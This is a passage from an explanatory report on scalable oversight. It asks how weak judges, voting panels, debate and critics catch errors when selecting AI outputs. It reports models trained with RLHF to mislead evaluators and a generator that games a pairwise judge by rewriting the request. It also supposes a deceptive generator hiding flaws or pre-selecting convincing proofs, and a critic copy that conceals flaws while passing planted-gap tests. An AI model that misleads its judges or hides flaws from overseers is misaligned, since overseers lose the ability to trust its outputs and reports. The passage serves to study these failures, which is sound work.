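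Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, doubt that ordinary training would have this effect. They found that the original code cut the passages so short during training that the generator did not have enough text to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model was not given the passage at all. When they repeated the training with the general reward model, gave both models the full text, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

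The critics also ran the newer model with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the only reason for the original result. They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues reply in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that cutting long inputs is common in training, and that a reward model without the passage represents people who have no time to read it.

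The critics object to how the models were trained, not to how Wen and colleagues measured the evaluators' errors. The trained models did mislead people more often, but we don't know how often ordinary training produces such models. The flawed set-up resembles oversight by a weak judge in that a reward model without access to the passage can only reward what sounds right. It differs in that the generator usually had no way to work out the answer either, so it could do little except persuade, whereas selection is meant for generators that are sometimes right.

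### Wrong answers on purpose

Training can produce outputs that look deliberate even though nobody asked for them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a generator trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers. The generator learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met, which could lead the judge to mark down the other answer. This tactic raised the generator's score on a public benchmark.

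Most experiments on deliberate errors instruct a model to argue for a wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), experimenters randomly assigned a model one of two answers to a question about a story, and the model argued for it. People who hadn't read the whole story picked the wrong answer 22% of the time. The model was defending a wrong answer only about half the time, so it may have succeeded in up to about 44% of those cases. It often did so by quoting passages that seemed to support the answer and leaving out those that refuted it.

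Instructing a model to persuade may not make its explanations much more misleading, though. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers involving images as well as text. Attaching a plain explanation to a wrong answer lowered the average rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, and attaching a deliberately persuasive one lowered it by 12.5. The effect varied widely among the judges, and two of the stronger ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when explanations were attached.

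*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from experience which language models to distrust. Participants discussed a series of two-choice questions about science, logic and probability with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, models that had always been right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, and models that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the models that had always been right and 48% for those that had always been wrong. A human judge who never finds out which of her picks were wrong is in the same position as the participants who got no feedback.

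A small n also offers less protection against a generator that deceives on purpose. The earlier limit of n·q on the probability of submitting a disaster is reassuring only if q, the share of disastrous outputs, is tiny. If the generator puts the same hidden flaw in all its proofs, q is close to 1, and the officer can't avoid the flaw by reading more proofs or fewer. A capable generator could also draft thousands of proofs privately and show her only the one it expects her to accept. The formula for selection pressure would give zero because she saw only one candidate, even though the generator had already selected that proof to win her approval.

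### What carries over to pure selection

Pure selection rules out some of the damage seen in training because it doesn't teach the generator what the judge accepts. Selection can only find errors that the generator already makes, whereas training created errors that had not fooled any of Zhou's judges before. A judge that only accepts or rejects also can't do worse than random sampling on a task where t exceeds f. True accuracy barely changed in Zhou's best-of-16 experiment, but training reduced it to nearly zero in Wang's worst case, even though the judge started out much better than chance.

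Comparing training with best-of-n selection by how far each moves the generator's outputs can make selection look safer than it is, because much of the movement in training may do nothing to fool the judge. In two of the pairings for which Wang reports this distance, the generator had moved 5 to 16 nats by the time the judge's false-positive rate was 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. Best-of-n needs about 400 samples to move the outputs 5 nats and about 20 million to move them 16. But most of the generator's movement did nothing to fool the judge. In the pairing that moved least, the false-positive rate rose from 27% to about 49%, and the smallest shift in the generator's wrong answers that produces this rise is about 0.1 nats, less than the 0.2 nats from picking the better of two answers.

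If the judge misses many errors, selection can often pick wrong answers even from a small number of samples. The 58.8-point gap on LiveCodeBench appeared with only 16 samples. Training is the greater danger for a judge with a low f. Such a judge can withstand a modest n because it passes few of the generator's wrong answers, but training can make the generator produce those answers often.

This comparison also assumes that selection acts alone, which is rarely true because most deployed generators have already been trained on human approval. Zhou's results suggest that errors that fool one judge will often fool others, so the officer may receive errors that earlier training made convincing to people like her.

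An officer who selects proofs for the engineers is only selecting, but if the foundation later trains the next generator on her picks, her blind spots will shape what it writes. Zhou's self-play does little more than this. The judge chooses among four answers, the generator learns from the choices, and the process repeats.

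## Helping the judge with critics, debate and further judges

The foundation could help the officer judge by asking other officers for their verdicts, or by having another model look for errors and report them to her. Unlike methods that limit selection pressure, these aids are meant to improve her judgement. To be useful for selection, an aid has to catch errors she would otherwise miss. It has to lower her false-positive rate, f, on the wrong proofs she is inclined to accept, because those are the ones she will pick.

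### Votes from more judges

Suppose three officers read every proof. Each accepts 88% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones, and their mistakes are independent. If the foundation submits only proofs that all three accept, each acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 4.4, so three multiply them by 85. With a solve rate of 3%, 72% of the submitted proofs are correct, compared with 12% for one officer. If the foundation instead used a majority vote among nine such officers, 61% would be correct.

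Now suppose the officers share a blind spot: 15% of the wrong proofs contain a gap that no officer can see. Each officer also accepts about 6% of the other wrong proofs, so her f is still 20%. A proof that all three accept is correct only 12% of the time, the same as with one officer, and the panel rejects nearly a third of the correct proofs. A majority vote does slightly better, but its precision can't rise above 17% however many officers join, because the vote always accepts the wrong proofs whose gap no officer can see.

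Language models seem to be closer to the second case. Iyengar found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers in his MATH-500 data fooled at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently, at the same average rate of 51%, at most about 15% of the answers would have fooled that many. Training against a judge can add to the shared errors, as it did for the panel of three model families that still accepted most of a trained generator's wrong answers.

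### When asking again lowers precision

Asking the same judge again, or asking more judges, can make accepted answers less reliable. Let T_k be the share of correct answers that a majority of k calls accepts, and F_k the share of wrong answers. Iyengar proves that, when the pool is large, k calls give lower precision than one call exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1.

Voting does harm if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones, because it replaces t/f with T_k/F_k in the odds formula.

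In his example, the solve rate is 40%. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and never accepts the other 10%, so repeated calls don't affect which correct answers it accepts. Of the wrong answers, 60% are convincing and pass any single call with probability 75%, while the other 40% pass with probability 5%. One call therefore accepts 47% of the wrong answers. With unlimited calls, a majority vote accepts all the convincing wrong answers and none of the others, so F rises from 47% to 60% and precision falls from 0.561 to 0.500.

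Taking a majority vote over more calls makes each answer more likely to get the verdict that most calls give it. If the judge asks only once, she may happen to get one of the few calls that catch a convincing error, but if she asks many times, the other calls outvote those few. Voting can help correct answers even more than it helps wrong ones. If every correct answer in the example passed a single call with probability 60%, a majority vote over unlimited calls would accept all of them, and precision would rise from 0.460 to 0.526, even though the judge would also accept more wrong answers.

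Iyengar found both patterns in real judges. On MATH-500, replacing one call with a majority vote of nine, each to a randomly chosen judge, raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, but average precision and the share of correct picks hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The share of questions with a correct pick rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 with 64.

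Those gains were measured without counting the budget the calls use. When every call used budget that could have gone to another candidate, always making nine calls was never the best plan. On GPQA, it scored 3.8 points lower than the best split between candidates and calls, and always making one call scored 2.6 points lower.

### How many votes a panel is worth

If every pair of judges has errors with the same correlation ρ, the average of k votes is as noisy as the average of

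k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. A correlation of only 0.2 reduces ten judges to about three and a half. Adding judges can never bring the total above 1/ρ, or five in this case.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that judges after the fifth added almost nothing. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates 3.51 independent votes for a panel of ten open models, even when all ten agree. Choosing judges from different model families, or giving them different prompts, did not remove the errors they shared. An operator who counts ten approvals as ten pieces of evidence will be much too confident.

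These figures are averages over all the answers in a test. The results may well be worse under selection, because it favours the wrong answers that every judge rates highly.

### Weighting judges by their accuracy

A panel can do better if the operator knows which judges are more reliable. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method that estimates this from very few known correct answers. Weaver combines 33 reward models and language-model judges, most of them ordinary open models. It first turns their scores into accept-or-reject votes and drops the judges that seem least useful.

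Weaver then estimates each judge's error rates from how often the judges agree. If judges i and j make independent mistakes, both accept a random answer with probability

p·t_i·t_j + (1 − p)·f_i·f_j.

The operator can observe this rate without knowing which answers are right. Thirty-three judges form 528 pairs, which give more than enough equations to solve for the 66 unknown error rates. Labels for about 1% of the questions supply the solve rate, p. Once the error rates are known, the odds formula gives each judge's approval a weight of t_i/f_i.

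In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The last column gives recovery, counted from the first sample.

| Selection by | Average accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| First sample, no selection | 68.4% | 0% |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1% | 3% |
| Majority vote over answers | 72.2% | 16% |
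| Leading reward model alone | 72.7% | 18% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 82% |
| Perfect judge | 91.9% | 100% |

This is a very large gain, given that averaging the same judges achieves little. But "weak" here means imperfect, not less capable than the generator. The largest judges had 72 billion parameters and the generator had 70 billion. In a second test, the generator and the largest judges each had 8 billion parameters, and accuracy rose from 57.2% with a majority vote to 70.0%. Neither test shows how well the method works when all the judges are much less capable than the generator.

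The method also assumes that judges err independently once we know whether an answer is correct. If several judges share a blind spot, they agree more often, and the method is liable to overestimate their accuracy and give them too much weight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains from additional judges to correlated biases on hard questions. They also report that Weaver does poorly on a set of olympiad-style problems where correct answers are rare, which is where an overseer would most want help. One variant sorts questions by the observed share of correct answers, which can't be measured without ground truth.

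Iyengar's results with Weaver's released scores are more mixed. Picking the answer with the highest score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, well above the 81% or so from ordinary judges. On GPQA it gave only about 43%, worse than a single call to a randomly chosen judge (46% to 49%). Saad-Falcon and colleagues used a newer generator and report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a smaller and harder selection of the same questions. The two tests differ in too many ways to say which is typical, so the foundation would have to test such a panel on its own lemmas before relying on it.

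### Finer scores from one judge

A single judge can also provide more information than its final mark. A language model asked for a mark assigns a probability to every possible mark, but an ordinary judge reports only the most likely one. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) instead use the average of all the marks, weighted by probability. They also repeat each evaluation and split it into three criteria: whether the work meets the requirements, whether the output looks right, and whether the logs show errors.

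Probability-weighted averages mainly help by breaking ties. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared two attempts at speeding up a database query, only one of which was correct. With marks from one to five, it gave both the same mark in 88 of 100 runs and preferred the correct one in the other 12. Breaking the ties with a coin toss would have picked the correct attempt about 56 times. With probability-weighted averages, the judge ranked the correct attempt higher in 69 runs, and this rose to 77 with a scale of 20 marks.

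Each change improved accuracy by two to four percentage points over many pairs of attempts. Kwok and colleagues then used the full method to select finished work, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge in the two coding tests.

| Benchmark | Candidates per task | Average single attempt | Selected | Perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 (command-line tasks) | 5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
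| SWE-bench Verified | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

On MedAgentBench, which simulates work with patient records, selection raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 70.2% to 73.3%.

These tests are more relevant to oversight than Weaver's, since GPT-5.5 wrote the Terminal-Bench candidates and is probably a good deal more capable than the judge. The gains are also much smaller. On Terminal-Bench, the 3.4-point gain is three more tasks out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, the candidates came from three models, and selection gained only 1.4 points over the best of them, which scores 76.8% alone.

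Kwok and colleagues point out that repetition reduces a judge's random variation but leaves her bias unchanged. The officer's errors in scoring research plans had a variance of 4. Suppose three-quarters of that variance comes from misjudgements she would repeat every time she read the same plan. If she scores each of 100 plans enough times to average out the rest, the expected true value of her pick rises from 1.12 to 1.25. If all of her error were random, it would rise to 2.51.

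### Debaters who have read the story

Votes and averages make better use of what the judges already know. Debate is supposed to give the judge new information, because two models argue for opposite answers and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge questions the model.

The best-known early success is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Its consultancy condition was the earlier experiment in which one model argued for a randomly assigned answer about a story the judge hadn't read. The debate condition added an opponent. In both conditions, the models could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations.

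| Help for the judge | Language-model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The experimenters also used best-of-n to make the arguments more persuasive. Each debater or consultant drafted several arguments (16 in the main comparison), and another model chose the one a judge would probably find most convincing. In consultancy, choosing from more drafts made the judge less accurate, because it helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. In debate, the judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. Across 20 debaters built from four models, those assigned the correct answer had an advantage, which was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

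This is probably the most encouraging result for anyone worried about selection against a weak judge. Selection misled the judge when only one side used it, but helped her when both sides did. A likely reason is that an opponent can expose a misleading quotation by quoting the next sentence.

But the judges' main handicap was that they hadn't read the story, and the debaters could supply the missing passages. The foundation officer has the whole proof but needs help understanding it, which a verified quotation from line 12 won't provide.

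### Debate when nothing is hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of handicap. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about questions from nine sets, and judges ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself chose between two answers. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set. When the judge could not see a source text, debate made it more accurate than answering unaided, but less accurate than seeing the text. On mathematics, logic and science questions with nothing hidden, debate gave little or no advantage over answering unaided. Choosing the debaters' arguments by best-of-n had little effect on accuracy.

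Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, as a real generator would. The judge then found the consultant equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not, so t/f in the odds formula was about 1 and the judge's agreement was no evidence that the answer was correct. When the model chose its answer but had to face an opponent, judges accepted its correct answers slightly less often and its wrong answers much less often, which raised t/f, as an overseer would want.

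Judges were also more accurate with stronger debaters, though the effect was smaller than in the earlier study. The judge's ability seems to affect results less predictably. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that in one setting debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the drop could be due to chance. In most settings, weaker AI judges gained much less from debate than people did.

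A weak judge may have trouble following a debate between two skilled opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead has the two models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a shared conclusion, which the judge then checks. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. But a judge who relies on the advisers' agreement has little protection when both make the same mistake.

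Most of these experiments only told existing models to argue, and none of them tests the theoretical case for debate, which concerns debaters that have trained against each other until neither can improve.

### A single critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests a simpler arrangement that is closer to the officer's situation. A strong model writes a solution and argues for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. Neither copy has to defend an answer it rejects, and the judge can see the whole problem. The tasks were 976 programming problems and the 120 visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few worked examples.

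The table compares this with the same arrangement without a critic. F1 measures accuracy and is averaged over the two verdicts, so a judge can't inflate it by always giving the same verdict. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had itself checked the solution instead of summarising what the others said.

| Generator and critic | Judge | Task | Change in judge's F1, in points | Judge checked, without → with critic |
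|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 (may be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 (may be chance) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic typically gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which the program fails. Using a second independent consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain on the programming problems.

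The paper proposes two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's objections as claims to check. Both conditions held in the first three pairings and failed in the last two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule. The size of the gain depends on wording too, since a simpler prompt for the judge halved the first figure to 7.3 points.

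The model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, but that was not enough to ensure a gain. The judge doesn't have to be nearly as capable as the generator. Gemini 3 Flash gained even though it can solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Puzzles may suit a weaker judge because it can test a proposed rule on the worked examples.

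Letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing. The three judges that benefited gave the same verdict with rebuttals as without them 94% to 99% of the time. The foundation could therefore get most of the benefit by showing the officer one critique of each proof. If this reduced her f from 20% to 10% and she still accepted 88% of correct proofs, the precision of her picks would rise from 12% to 21%. That is useful for sorting proofs, but still far too low for engineers to rely on.

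### Overseers with known flaws

In all these experiments, researchers had to guess why the judge went wrong. One team avoided this by building overseers with known flaws. It used a simplified form of Codenames, a party game in which one player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to the good words on the table and away from the bad ones. Here the partner was a program that guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. A clue's true score was the number of good words guessed before the bad one.

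The generator, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, learned to give clues that scored highly with an overseer, another program that compared words two at a time. A lazy overseer skimped on checking the good words, a negligent one ignored some of the bad words, and a biased one misjudged how similar words were to the clue.

The team tried two aids. In consultancy, the generator listed its clue's target words, and the overseer only had to decide whether the partner would guess them all. This fully compensated for laziness. With critiques, a second model named a bad word that it claimed the partner would guess before one of the targets, and the overseer only had to decide whether the claim was right. This fully compensated for negligence. Neither aid helped with bias. The code guaranteed these results, so they illustrate the logic of the aids rather than test it. An aid can take over work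 that the overseer fails to do, but she still has to make the final comparison herself, and bias affects that comparison.

In the experiment, both aids slowed training but reduced the overseer's work. With a flawless overseer and no aid, the generator reached an average true score of 2.7 within about 50 training steps. It needed about 200 with consultancy and 300 with critiques, and each critique step took about twice as much computing as a consultancy step. The overseer made 9.0 comparisons per clue without help, 4.5 with consultancy and 2.3 with critiques. The aids could therefore be worthwhile for an officer whose time costs more than computer time.

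The team also gave the generator a bonus for clues that a flawed overseer scored higher than a flawless one would. When an unaided overseer ignored one of the four bad words, a moderate bonus lowered the true score by about 0.65 and the overseer's score by only about 0.05. Fooling the overseer was harder with consultancy, even though consultancy doesn't correct for ignored bad words. With twice the bonus and an overseer that ignored two bad words, the true score fell by only about 0.3.

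Before training any models, the team had used best-of-n to search for clues with the highest reward, including the bonus. At similar pressure and with the same bonus, the search exploited the overseer more than the trained model did. The team wasn't sure why, but suspected that the search could fit noise in the similarity scores. A search can find a word whose score happens to be wrong in one game, whereas a trained model mostly learns patterns that work across many games.

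This counts against the idea that selection is always gentler than training, but it doesn't closely model the officer's choice. The search drew its clues at random from a fixed distribution, not from a model trying to solve the task. The bonus also used a flawless overseer's scores to find the most damaging clues, and no honest operator would select that way.

### Whether to trust the critic

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judges that benefited from a critic scored within three F1 points of it. They had in effect adopted its judgement. An officer with a good critic therefore makes roughly the critic's mistakes instead of her own, so how far she can rely on her picks depends on what those mistakes are.

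Suppose a critic finds a real gap in 70% of wrong proofs and raises a convincing but mistaken objection to 10% of correct ones, and the officer rejects every proof the critic objects to. If the critic is as likely to find the gaps she misses as any others, the share of wrong proofs she accepts (f) falls from 20% to 6%, the share of correct proofs she accepts (t) falls from 88% to 79%, and the precision of her picks rises from 12% to 29%. If a critic with the same overall accuracy finds only gaps she would have noticed herself, f stays at 20%, t still falls to 79%, and precision falls to 11%.

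So an aid needs to give the judge information whose errors differ from her own. Running a program does this, and so does a genuine quotation from a text she hasn't read. An answer she works out before seeing the candidate can also help, if she can produce one. A tenth model trained on much the same data as the other nine may add very little such information.

A stronger critic usually knows more that the judge doesn't, but if it is as capable as the generator, the foundation has the same reason to doubt both. The officer can partly protect herself by checking the critic's objections. If it claims that line 14 divides by zero when x = 2, she can put in the number and see. But when the critic raises no objection, she has nothing to check. In most of their errors in the five pairings, the critics endorsed a wrong solution rather than inventing a flaw in a correct one.

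Those critics were trying to help, but a critic that is a copy of the generator might not report a flaw that the generator deliberately hid. A weaker model that the foundation trusts would be less likely to withhold flaws, but it would also miss more of those that a strong generator can hide. Testing a critic on planted gaps would measure its ability but not its honesty, since it could report every planted gap and then fail to report a real one it had found.
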